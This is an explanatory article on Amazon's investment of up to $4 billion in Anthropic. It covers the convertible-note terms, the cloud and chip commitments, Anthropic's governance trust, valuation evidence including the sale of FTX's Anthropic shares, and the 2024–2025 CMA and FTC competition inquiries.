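# Amazon's investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic, 2023–2024

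## The agreement of September 2023

On 25 September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Amazon paid $1.25 billion at once and kept the right to add another $2.75 billion, which it did on 27 March 2024. In return it received convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, its primary cloud provider. Amazon did not take a seat on Anthropic's board.

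Anthropic makes Claude, a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, such as answering questions, writing code or summarising legal documents. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both former vice presidents of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 and promoted it as a safer kind of AI developer. Training and running foundation models requires many specialised chips, which young companies mostly rent from cloud providers that sell computing time in their own data centres. AWS was the largest of these providers, with nearly a third of the market, according to Meyer (2023) in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*.

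### Anthropic and Google before the deal

Google backed Anthropic before Amazon did, investing $300 million at the end of 2022 for an estimated 10% of the company, according to Confino's *What is Anthropic?* (2023). *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, put Google's investment at almost $400 million. If $300 million did buy a tenth of Anthropic, the company was then worth about $3 billion. When Anthropic next raised money, in May 2023, TechCrunch reported a valuation of nearly $5 billion.

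Google's investment also came with a cloud arrangement. Early in 2023 Anthropic named Google its "preferred cloud provider", and about nine months later it named AWS its "primary" provider. Anthropic had been an AWS customer since 2021, so the September agreement expanded an existing relationship. Google remained a shareholder and supplier.

### The terms

Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, confirmed on the day of the announcement that the first investment was $1.25 billion. Amazon could choose whether to invest the remaining $2.75 billion. Fortune (2024) later reported that Amazon could do so through another convertible note before the end of March 2024. Amazon therefore had about six months to watch Anthropic's progress before deciding whether to invest the rest.

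Amazon and Anthropic announced that AWS would be Anthropic's primary cloud provider for "mission critical workloads", including safety research and the development of future models. Anthropic planned to run most of its workloads on AWS. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined the partnership a year later and described the supply of computing as non-exclusive, which left Anthropic free to rent from Google or any other provider. The CMA learned what share of its computing Anthropic bought from AWS in 2023, but the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) omits the figure because the regulator removed commercially confidential details at the companies' request.

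Anthropic also agreed to build, train and deploy its future models on two families of chips that Amazon designs. Trainium chips are for training, in which a model learns from data, and Inferentia chips are for inference, which means running the trained model. AWS advertised both as cheaper than competing hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest up to $4B in generative AI developer Anthropic* (2023) repeats AWS's claim that Inferentia offered up to 230% more throughput and 70% lower cost, but these are the seller's own figures and only weak evidence of how well the chips would run Claude.

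The two companies described this commitment slightly differently. Amazon said Anthropic would use the chips for its future foundation models and mentioned no other chips. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* adds that they would be used "in addition to existing solutions" for training and deployment. Anthropic's wording therefore allowed it to keep training on other chips, and neither announcement set a minimum quantity of Amazon's.

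The companies also agreed to collaborate on future generations of Trainium and Inferentia. Such collaboration helps a chip designer because a developer of large models can report where a chip wastes time or runs short of memory before the next design is final. The announcements did not specify how many engineers each company would assign or who would own the results.

Anthropic also made a long-term commitment to offer future generations of Claude on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service through which businesses can use models from several developers, and customise them with their own data, without having to run the models themselves. Anthropic had announced its support for Bedrock in April 2023. In October the service's other suppliers included Cohere, Stability AI and Amazon itself, whose models were called Titan. The commitment was again not exclusive, and the CMA noted in 2024 that customers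 could also get Claude through Google's cloud and from Anthropic directly.

The September announcement promised AWS customers early access to certain features for customising Claude. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, went further a month later on Amazon's *Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), calling this "exclusive early access". The exclusivity he described covered early use of those features, not access to the models.

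The agreement also let Amazon's own engineers build with Claude through Bedrock, to improve existing services and create new ones. The CMA classed this as a non-exclusive licence, so Anthropic could license the same models to Amazon's competitors.

### Convertible notes and the "minority stake"

A convertible note is a loan that can convert into shares. The company must repay the amount lent, called the principal, unless the note converts first. The conversion price is the amount of principal that the investor exchanges for one share.

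Suppose an investor lends a start-up $1 million on a note with a conversion price of $10 a share. Ignoring interest, the note converts into $1,000,000 ÷ $10 = 100,000 shares. If each share is worth $50 at conversion, the investor gets $5 million of stock for a $1 million loan. If each is worth only $4, the stock is worth $400,000, and an investor with the choice would rather be repaid the $1 million, assuming the start-up can pay it.

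Many start-up notes convert at the price set in the next funding round, often with a discount, instead of at a fixed price. If the note in the example had worked that way, without a discount, and the next round had priced shares at $50, the investor would have received 20,000 shares worth $1 million, and the rise in value would have gone to the existing shareholders. Amazon's notes resemble the fixed-price version. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes them as converting into a number of shares fixed years before Anthropic's stock market listing. Amazon therefore stood to gain from any growth in Anthropic's value after the companies settled the terms.

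The announcements did not explain how the investment was structured. Amazon wrote that it would have "a minority ownership position" and Anthropic that Amazon would take "a minority stake", so reporters wrote that Amazon was buying part of the company. Amazon declined to give Confino further details. A year later, the CMA disclosed that the investment consisted of two notes, convertible into non-voting equity "in certain circumstances". A holder of such notes is a creditor until they convert, so Amazon had a claim that could become ownership, generally without voting rights. The published decision does not specify the circumstances that would trigger conversion, and the passage directly after the description of the notes is redacted.

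"Minority stake" was reasonable shorthand for Amazon's economic interest, but it described Amazon's legal position poorly and did not indicate the size of the stake. The companies disclosed neither a percentage nor a valuation, and the percentage would have depended heavily on the valuation. If Amazon had simply bought new shares at a value of $5 billion for the existing company, $1.25 billion would have bought 20% of the enlarged company (1.25 ÷ 6.25) and the full $4 billion about 44% (4 ÷ 9). At a value of $20 billion, the full sum would have bought about 17%. An outsider in September 2023 could not tell which of these was closer to the truth.

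### What each company wanted

Anthropic needed money and chips. It said in its announcement that training advanced models "requires extensive resources". The company had raised a little over $1 billion in its first two years or so. According to internal documents that TechCrunch obtained in the spring of 2023, it hoped to raise up to $5 billion to build a far more powerful model called Claude Next. Amazon's commitment could cover most of that. Most advanced AI work ran on Nvidia processors, which were expensive and often hard to get, and Amazon could offer its own chips as another source of supply.

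Anthropic also avoided depending on one cloud company by taking money from both Amazon and Google. Axios' *Amazon makes billion-dollar AI move with Anthropic* (2023) quotes the Wall Street Journal's contrast with OpenAI, whose partnership with Microsoft was exclusive. The non-exclusive terms let Anthropic keep the advantage of having two competing suppliers.

Competition with Microsoft was a major reason for Amazon's investment. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, whose software ran in Microsoft's data centres, and developers who built on OpenAI's models brought business to Microsoft's cloud. AWS was bigger, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it was widely seen as a laggard in generative AI because it had neither a hit product nor a well-known exclusive partner. Amazon's Titan models had not closed the gap, and Meyer thought Anthropic was "way ahead" of anything Amazon had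 developed. Poonam Goyal, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the investment might do little for AWS's finances in the near term but showed that Amazon took Microsoft's lead seriously.

The agreement filled only part of that gap, since Anthropic did not become an exclusive partner. Selipsky presented this as a way to give customers a choice, because no single model would suit them all. He and Jassy argued that companies that already kept their data on AWS would want to use AI models there too. If they were right, Amazon could profit from Claude without exclusive rights to it, because it would earn money whenever an AWS customer used the model through Bedrock.

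Amazon had a further reason to invest in Anthropic. It was trying to compete with Nvidia through its Trainium chips, and having a leading model developer as a customer could persuade others to try them. John Blackledge, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told clients that the deal demonstrated the capabilities of AWS's hardware. This went further than the evidence, because Anthropic had so far offered only a plan to use the chips and no results from training a new Claude on them. Jassy was more modest on the earnings call, saying he expected the collaboration to help Amazon keep improving the chips' performance for their price.

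Some of the money was likely to return to Amazon, since Anthropic would be spending heavily on AWS. Axios observed that much of the value in big technology companies' investments in AI start-ups came as computing rather than dollars. The September announcements did not specify how much Anthropic had to spend with AWS, or whether any of the investment came as computing credits, so it is hard to say how far this was true of Amazon's $4 billion.

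### Governance and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic said that its corporate governance "remains unchanged" and that its Long-Term Benefit Trust would continue to guide the company under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments on testing and managing the risks of more capable models. Neither company's announcement mentioned a board seat for Amazon or the rights to consult and advise Anthropic's management that the CMA later recorded.

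The Trust was new and unusual. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against the financial interests of stockholders. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law does not make directors accountable to the public, however, and in an ordinary corporation only the stockholders elect and remove them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the Trust as a remedy because its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and can choose some of its directors.

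That power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which Anthropic created for the Trust at the close of its Series C funding round in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped to design the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Each step depended on the passage of time or on fundraising milestones, but Anthropic said that the Trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. When Anthropic pointed to the Trust in September 2023, the trustees could choose at most one of the five directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class T directors make up a majority of the board's authorised members.

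At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat to be elected by Series C and later investors. Amazon invested after the Series C, but its notes convert into non-voting stock, which would not ordinarily give it a vote for that seat.

Anthropic expected the trustees to leave daily decisions and ordinary commercial strategy to the company and focus on rare, high-stakes questions, such as whether its leaders had good reason to assess a model for catastrophic risks before rushing it to market. The trustees were entitled to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. They could also ask for information, though Anthropic could refuse on some grounds, including customer confidentiality. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, among them Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research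 Center, which studies AI safety. Trustees served one-year terms and would elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

Most changes to the Trust needed the trustees' consent, but a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without that consent. Morley and colleagues call this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders if the trustees misuse their position. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust's power grew, on the theory that an experiment needs more room for correction early on.

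*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic about the same provision. It mainly objects that Anthropic had not published the Trust's details and had never publicly shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. The objection has merit, because the value of the safeguard depends on how large the supermajority must be and who holds the votes, and neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the threshold in their accounts. Amazon's investment probably weakened the Trust less than an equally large purchase of ordinary shares would have, because non-voting stock does not normally count in such a vote.

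## The second payment, Anthropic's valuation and the sale of FTX's shares, 2024

Amazon paid Anthropic the remaining $2.75 billion on 27 March 2024, four days before its right to do so expired. CRN's *Amazon Completes $4B Investment In AI Startup Anthropic* (2024), citing Amazon's regulatory filing for 2023, reported that this payment, like the first, took the form of a convertible note.

Anthropic had made progress since September. At the start of March it had released the Claude 3 family of models. Opus, the most powerful model, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini in areas including undergraduate-level knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra beat the smaller Claude 3 models on some of the same tests. Anthropic and AWS had also begun working with the consulting firm Accenture to help companies build on Claude. Other investors had invested at a much higher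 share price than in May 2023. Anthropic was still working with Amazon's rival Google, and had committed to using its chips as well as Amazon's (Day and Metz, 2024, *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings*).

If the September agreement fixed the second note's conversion price, Amazon could lend in March on terms set before Anthropic's share price rose, and would have had little reason to let its right to do so lapse. Neither company said at the time whether the agreement fixed the conversion price.

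Some observers doubted that the investment had given Amazon a lasting advantage. Goldman (2024), in *Why Amazon's multi-billion dollar AI alliance with Anthropic isn't the game-changer*, argued that Amazon needed Claude but could not use it to set itself apart from competitors, because Google was also Anthropic's partner. AWS had 31% of the cloud market in the last quarter of 2023, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%, and both rivals were growing with the help of generative AI. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called Amazon's own AI announcements in 2023 "lackluster" and saw the investment as partly a response to shareholder pressure. She also doubted that Amazon's chips would win customers quickly. Most developers wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rework it for Amazon's chips, a problem for every customer Amazon hoped would follow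 Anthropic onto Trainium. Woo did not, however, rule out AWS succeeding.

### Why the investment set no public valuation

When an investor buys new shares, anyone who knows the price and the number of shares can calculate the company's value. A convertible note allows the same calculation only if its conversion price is public, and the price for Amazon's notes was not. Fortune (2026) still described their conversion terms as undisclosed in June 2026.

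An inference circulated in September 2023 that Anthropic had to be worth at least $8 billion, because Amazon was to pay $4 billion for a minority stake, which is less than half. The reasoning works if an investor buys $4 billion of new shares at one price on one day. Even then it adds very little, because investors had valued Anthropic at about $4.55 billion in May, and adding Amazon's $4 billion to that already gives $8.55 billion.

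Amazon's deal did not fit the assumption anyway, because Amazon had committed only $1.25 billion, for which the same reasoning gives a minimum valuation of $2.5 billion. Amazon might never invest the other $2.75 billion, or might invest it at a different price.

Suppose Anthropic was worth $3 billion before the deal and Amazon's first payment, $1.25 billion, bought shares at that value. Amazon would have owned 1.25 ÷ 4.25, or about 29%. Suppose the company was worth $12 billion six months later, just before Amazon paid the remaining $2.75 billion. The second payment would have bought 2.75 ÷ 14.75, or about 19%, and diluted the first holding to about 24%. Amazon would have ended with roughly 43%, still a minority, for $4 billion in total, even though Anthropic would have been worth only $4.25 billion in September, including Amazon's money.

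The inference also fails if the companies leave the conversion price to be set at a later funding round. Amazon's share would then depend on Anthropic's value at that round, so a minority stake would not be evidence of its value in September. Even a price fixed at signing may differ from the company's value that day, because the two sides can agree on a premium or a discount.

Databases of start-up funding have sometimes filled in the missing valuation incorrectly. Longterm Wiki's *Series D (Amazon Strategic Investment)* lists the $4 billion as an equity purchase in September 2023 at a valuation of $18 billion. A check elsewhere on Longterm Wiki correctly attributes that valuation to a separate $750 million round, which the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led in early 2024.

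### The priced rounds

Anthropic sold shares at known prices in the same period. Forge, a marketplace for private company shares, estimates each post-money valuation (the value including the new money) on its page *Anthropic stock*, using the certificates of incorporation that Anthropic filed. Forge's dates can fall well after investors committed their money.

| Date | Round | Price per share | Post-money valuation |
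|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Series B | $11.23 | $4.02 billion |
| May 2023 | Series C | $11.23 | $4.55 billion |
| October 2023 | Series D, first part | $30.00 | $14.55 billion |
| March 2024 | Series D, later parts | $27.00 and $30.00 | $18.4 billion |

Anthropic's share price did not change between February and May 2023, and most of the increase in its valuation came from the $446 million it raised in Series C. The price then rose 2.7-fold between May and October. Forge names Google and its parent company, Alphabet, as the investors at the new price.

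From October to March the valuation rose by about another 25%, but the top price stayed at $30. Dividing each valuation by that price gives about 485 million shares in October and 613 million in March, so the increase came from a larger number of shares. At $30, the reported $750 million round would account for only 25 million of the extra shares. Options promised to staff or shares set aside for convertible notes could explain much of the rest, but Forge gives no breakdown.

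This may also explain why news reports at the time gave different valuations. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) mentions talks in late 2023 to raise $750 million at $18.4 billion, and then a report in The Information that Anthropic had raised money at $15 billion. The lower valuation is close to Forge's for October and the higher one matches Forge's for March, so both could correspond to a share price of $30.

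Investors can pay very different prices per share under the same headline valuation. For Anthropic's March 2025 round, Forge lists some new shares at $56.09 and others at $20.93, all at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Forge does not give the reason, but prices agreed in earlier notes could explain the difference.

### How FTX came to own part of Anthropic

FTX's bankruptcy provided a second source of evidence on Anthropic's value. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, had invested $500 million in Anthropic when it had about 40 employees and had not yet released Claude. He and Dario Amodei moved in the same circles and were both concerned about the dangers of powerful AI, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*.

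Accounts date FTX's purchase of its Anthropic shares to either 2021 or 2022, and both years have some basis. The crypto news site Unchained wrote, in a report on a court motion by FTX's administrators, that the FTX subsidiary Clifton Bay paid the money in October 2021. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-generated news report, says the money turned into preferred shares during the Series B round in 2022. The share count supports this. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) puts the holding at 44,539,240 Series B preferred shares, and $500 million divided by that number is $11.23 a share, the Series B price.

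FTX's stake was originally 13.56% of Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*, which cites Reuters. Anthropic then issued shares to other investors, and by January 2024 FTX's stake was 7.84% on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that Anthropic might still have to issue. Many reports in 2024 stated that FTX had bought "8%" for $500 million, which would mean that Anthropic was worth about $6.3 billion at the time. That calculation combines the original price with the later percentage, and using the original percentage instead gives a valuation of about $3.7 billion.

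FTX collapsed in November 2022 with $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts. Its founder later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The administrators who took over, led by John Ray, had to sell the company's assets to repay its creditors. They first tried to sell the Anthropic shares in June 2023, but the attempt failed after due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before a purchase, stalled for months, according to cryptonewz (2024). The delay turned out to be fortunate, because at the $11.23 a share that investors had paid in May, the whole holding was worth only $500 million, exactly what FTX had spent on it.

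In October 2023, prosecutors in Bankman-Fried's criminal case asked the court to stop his lawyers from telling the jury how much the Anthropic stake was worth. They argued that its value was irrelevant because the money had come from FTX's customers. Before sentencing, the defence argued that the "money has always been available". The profit on the investment helped the creditors, but it did not show that FTX had been entitled to invest their money.

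### The sale

In February 2024 the administrators asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell FTX's Anthropic shares by auction or privately. They wanted to sell while investors were enthusiastic about AI and before Anthropic diluted the stake further by issuing more shares. According to the news site The Block, the administrators kept their target price secret to avoid discouraging higher offers. Some FTX customers also claimed the shares. According to crypto.news' *FTX receives go-ahead to sell its stake in AI startup Anthropic*, they accepted a compromise that let the sale proceed and allowed them to argue later that the proceeds were theirs. Judge John Dorsey approved the plan on 22 February.

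A month later, on 22 March, the estate filed agreements to sell about 29.5 million shares, two thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which has ties to Mubadala, an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. It agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares, more than half of those on offer, for nearly $500 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* repeats a CNBC report that FTX had ruled out investors from Saudi Arabia.

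Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, bought about 3.3 million shares for nearly $100 million. Unchained reported that Craig Falls, Jane Street's head of quantitative research, personally bought another $20 million worth. Funds managed by Fidelity agreed to pay a little over $44 million, and the Ford Foundation and the venture firm HOF Capital were also among the buyers. Grigera Naón's article attributes the entire $1.34 billion that FTX eventually raised to Jane Street, but the court documents show that the firm paid only a small part of it.

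The estate sold its last shares, about 15 million, a little over two months later, again at $30 each, for $452 million. G Squared, a venture capital fund, bought 4.5 million of them for about $135 million, according to Bitcoinist. The two sales together raised about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid, adding to the estate's $6.4 billion in cash. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* noted that the administrators expected to repay customers in full, partly thanks to the Anthropic shares.

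The March sale gives a rough value for Anthropic. If two thirds of FTX's stake sold for $884 million, the whole stake was worth about $1.33 billion, and if the stake was 8% of Anthropic, the company was worth about $16.6 billion. Using the exact share count, a price of $30 a share and the more precise 7.84% gives $17.0 billion. Both figures fall between Forge's valuations of $14.55 billion for October 2023 and $18.4 billion for March 2024.

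These valuations agree more closely than they appear to, because all are based on $30 a share and differ only in the number of shares counted. FTX's administrators were selling a large block under pressure to raise cash, and buyers often demand a discount from such sellers. The administrators still got the October price, slightly more than the $27 at which Anthropic issued some of its own new shares that March. But the buyers knew what Google had paid a few months before, so their price was probably not a wholly independent judgement of Anthropic's worth.

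The FTX estate sold its shares for far less than they would later have been worth. Anthropic split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). FTX's holding would have become about 445 million shares if the preferred stock had converted one for one before the adjustment for the split. At $83 each, the price in Anthropic's stock market listing that November (Anthropic, 2026), they would have been worth about $37 billion, nearly 28 times what the estate received.

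EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much larger estimate by applying the old 7.84% to a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This calculation leaves out the shares that Anthropic issued after 2024. At $1.5 trillion, a holding worth $37 billion is only about 2.5% of the company. The administrators also could not easily have waited for the higher price, since their job was to repay people who had already been without their money for more than a year.

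### How much of the rise was due to Amazon

Amazon announced its investment in September 2023, between the May round at $11.23 a share and the October round at $30. Amazon's backing may have caused some of the increase. A commitment of up to $4 billion made Anthropic less likely to run out of money, and gaining a large customer for its models and a second supplier of chips would also have reassured other investors.

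But the timing doesn't show how much Amazon's investment contributed to the gain. Google was willing to pay $30 a share and had its own reasons to keep Anthropic as a partner and cloud customer. Investors were also bidding up AI companies generally. In their February motion, FTX's administrators attributed the gain to "increased interest in AI and large language models".

Estimates of the price of Anthropic's shares in private trading do not show whether Amazon's investment raised it. Notice (2024), a company that tracks such prices, estimates that they rose 5% in the third quarter of 2023, which ended days after Amazon's announcement, and 97% in the fourth. Traders may have taken a few weeks to react to Amazon's investment, or they may have been responding to the price Google paid in October. Because private shares rarely trade, the estimates may also largely reflect the prices set in funding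 rounds.

The evidence that Amazon's second payment raised Anthropic's valuation is weaker. Investors had paid $30 a share the previous October, the buyers of FTX's shares agreed to pay about the same five days before Amazon's payment, and FTX's estate sold its remaining shares at $30 afterwards. Amazon had been free to make the payment since September, so investors may already have expected it. Notice's estimate of the share price rose by 24% in the second quarter of 2024, to $36.98, but that followed both Amazon's payment and the release of Claude 3.

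## Influence without a board seat: the antitrust inquiries of 2024 and 2025

By the end of March 2024 Amazon had invested its full $4 billion in Anthropic without gaining a board seat or votes. Competition regulators in the United States and Britain spent much of that year examining whether Amazon could influence Anthropic anyway.

Amazon consistently told the CMA that it had not acquired "material influence", the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under UK merger law. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) agreed, arguing in a submission to the CMA that Amazon was taking only a minority stake and that Anthropic remained a separate company, free to work with other partners. CCIA thought the signs of real influence would be a majority of the equity, board seats or veto rights. It warned that treating ordinary minority investments as mergers would drive away money that young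 companies need to compete with large ones.

A coalition of civil society groups argued in Article 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) that Amazon could influence Anthropic's commercial strategy. Their reasons were that Anthropic depended on AWS for computing, apparently had to use Amazon's chips, and had taken $4 billion from Amazon. They thought Amazon would not need an exclusive contract if moving to another cloud cost Anthropic too much. They also feared that Anthropic would avoid developing anything that competed directly with Amazon.

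The coalition somewhat overstated the terms. Anthropic had announced that it would use Amazon's chips alongside its existing ones, and it still had a partnership with Google. Even without an exclusive arrangement, Anthropic could have been dependent on Amazon if it could not have replaced AWS quickly. Neither company had published enough for an outsider to judge how long that would have taken.

The coalition was writing about competition, but its reasoning also applies to safety. It asked whether large investors were "driving" the direction of innovation at AI start-ups. An investor with that much leverage could press Anthropic to release a model before testing is complete. The Long-Term Benefit Trust offers only partial protection against such pressure, because the directors it elects also have to consider where the company will get its computing power.

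Early reporting suggested that Anthropic had kept more independence than OpenAI. Microsoft had access to GPT-4's weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and could have used them to recreate much of OpenAI's software. Two people familiar with the agreement told The Information, for its article *Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage*, that Amazon and Google had no such access to Anthropic's models.

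### The British inquiry

The CMA first wrote to Amazon about the partnership on 8 April 2024, twelve days after the second payment. On 24 April it invited public comments on the partnership and on Microsoft's deals with the AI start-ups Mistral and Inflection, according to a CMA press release (2024). The CMA asked whether Amazon's partnership had created a "relevant merger situation" and, if so, how it could affect competition in the UK. Comments closed on 9 May, and at the end of that month the CMA formally demanded information from Anthropic.

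The merger inquiry began on 8 August, with a deadline of 4 October, as the CMA's *Merger Update* (2024) records. The CMA announced its decision on 27 September and published the full text on 17 October.

A deal must meet several conditions before the CMA can judge its effect on competition. Two businesses must first "cease to be distinct", meaning they come under common ownership or control. Material influence is enough. To assess it, the CMA looks at whether the investor can affect the other company's strategic direction and ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. It considers the substance of the relationship more than its legal form, so influence may come from something other than shares.

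The deal must also be large enough in the UK. At the time, either the target company's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million or the two businesses together had to account for at least 25% of the supply of some good or service there. Once a deal is completed, the CMA has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when it learns the material facts, whichever is later.

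Amazon's partnership with Anthropic met neither of the CMA's size tests. Anthropic's UK turnover had not exceeded £70 million in its last financial year. The CMA then tried various ways of defining what the two companies supplied and measuring their combined share, using information from both companies and third parties, but found no basis for concluding that the share reached 25%.

CCIA had predicted this result. AWS was a large supplier of cloud computing, but Anthropic did not sell cloud computing, so combining them did not increase AWS's share. Both companies developed foundation models, but CCIA cited the CMA's count of more than 300 competitors in that field.

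The partnership did not meet the size thresholds for investigation, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It reached no conclusion on that question or on whether the partnership harmed competition. The CMA's *Amazon/Anthropic FNTQ* (2024), the notice it issued that day, states only that the partnership "does not qualify for investigation" on the information then available.

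Some accounts describe this as a clearance. Hervé, who was part of a team at the consulting firm CRA that advised Amazon on the case, wrote in *CMA clears Amazon’s partnership with Anthropic after phase 1 review* that the CMA had decided "to clear" the partnership. "Cleared" overstates the result, since it suggests that the CMA had examined Amazon's influence and found it harmless. The size tests measure how much business the companies do in Britain, so a company with small British sales could fail them even if an investor controlled it entirely.

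The CMA's reasoning also gave the coalition some support. It accepted that an agreement to supply computing can create material influence if the developer becomes dependent on the supplier, and that rights to consult and advise can contribute to such a finding. Before opening the case, its staff had made a preliminary judgement that there was a "reasonable chance" of meeting the test for an in-depth investigation, but the inquiry did not confirm it. The inquiry into Google's partnership with Anthropic ended the same way on 19 November, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

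CCIA had also warned that delaying the partnership would reduce the funding immediately available to Anthropic. This argument was weak here because Amazon had paid the full $4 billion before the CMA wrote to it. An inquiry could still have made Amazon or others more cautious about investing again.

### Amazon's rights to consult and advise

Most importantly, the inquiry made public rights that neither company had announced. Amazon told the CMA on 18 April 2024 that it has the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about them with Anthropic.

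As published, these rights let Amazon advise Anthropic but not block its decisions. Anthropic's managers were free to ignore the advice, but they might find that hard when it came from a company that was also their main cloud provider, a large creditor and an important seller of their product. The value of the rights therefore depended on how much Anthropic needed Amazon in other ways.

The published decision leaves out much of what a reader would need to assess this. The CMA redacted the examples of "significant business issues", so it is unclear whether they include releasing a model, raising money or selling the company. It also redacted something else that Anthropic "agreed to" in connection with the consultation right, and all of a third item in the list of Amazon's rights. A footnote cites five sub-clauses in a document Amazon supplied as the source for that item.

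The CMA also withheld AWS's share of Anthropic's computing in 2023, which would have been the most direct evidence of how much Anthropic depended on Amazon. If AWS had supplied 90%, Anthropic could hardly have trained a new model without it, whereas at 30% a dispute with Amazon would have been serious but more manageable. Even the exact figure would cover only the first months of the partnership, before Anthropic had moved much of its work to Amazon's chips.

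### The American study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had started earlier, in January 2024, when it sent orders to Amazon, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Such orders compel companies to supply information but do not accuse them of breaking the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was looking for evidence that cloud companies had required cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their investments, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024).

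In its orders, the FTC asked for the agreements themselves, the strategic reasons for them and documents showing how far each company influenced its partner's product launches, prices and hiring. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the FTC released a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on 17 January 2025.

The FTC staff report covers three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic and Google's with Anthropic. To protect commercial secrets, staff attributed many findings only to "one" cloud provider or "at least one" partnership. For example, staff found that executives at the cloud company could consult with or advise the developer in at least one partnership. The CMA's decision shows that Amazon had such a right. Staff also found that at least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions,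 but nothing published identifies that company as Amazon.

Staff wrote that multiple partnerships restricted or set conditions on how the developer could work with other cloud providers. "Multiple" means at least two, and Anthropic was a party to two of the three partnerships, so it had accepted such a term from Amazon, Google, or both. This is compatible with the CMA's description of Amazon's terms as non-exclusive, since a contract can limit what a company offers to a rival cloud without forbidding the company to use one.

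Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, which could include models, training methods or source code. Such access can be much more limited than having the model weights, so it does not contradict The Information's report.

### Circular spending

Anthropic had to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years, as much as Amazon's entire investment, according to the FTC staff report. Staff had obtained the companies' contracts but took the spending figure from the Wall Street Journal, and they gave no sign that it was wrong.

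Staff used the term "circular spending" for a cloud company investing in a developer that then spends much of the money on the investor's cloud. They thought this might reduce the cloud company's potential losses.

If Anthropic spends Amazon's $4 billion on AWS computing over five years, and that computing costs AWS $2.5 billion to supply, Amazon's net outlay is $2.5 billion for notes with $4 billion of principal. The saving would be smaller if Anthropic would have bought the same computing from AWS anyway, or if AWS could have sold the capacity to someone else. The second was realistic, because Amazon said in October 2024 that demand for AI computing exceeded supply.

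The investment gave Anthropic less freedom than $4 billion in unrestricted cash would have. Anthropic needed large amounts of computing power anyway, so the restriction mainly affected where the company could buy it.

One company in the study, which staff did not name, had claimed publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and that different teams had negotiated them. Staff found documents suggesting that multiple companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked. One cloud provider listed a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

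### The cost of leaving and what Amazon could learn

A spending commitment makes it expensive to leave a cloud provider before the contract ends, and technical obstacles can remain afterwards. Software written for Trainium and Inferentia uses Amazon's Neuron tools, which work only with those chips, and Amazon offers the chips only through its own cloud. If Anthropic relied on Trainium, it would therefore have to switch chips to leave AWS. Nvidia's CUDA posed the reverse obstacle, making it harder for developers to move to Amazon's chips.

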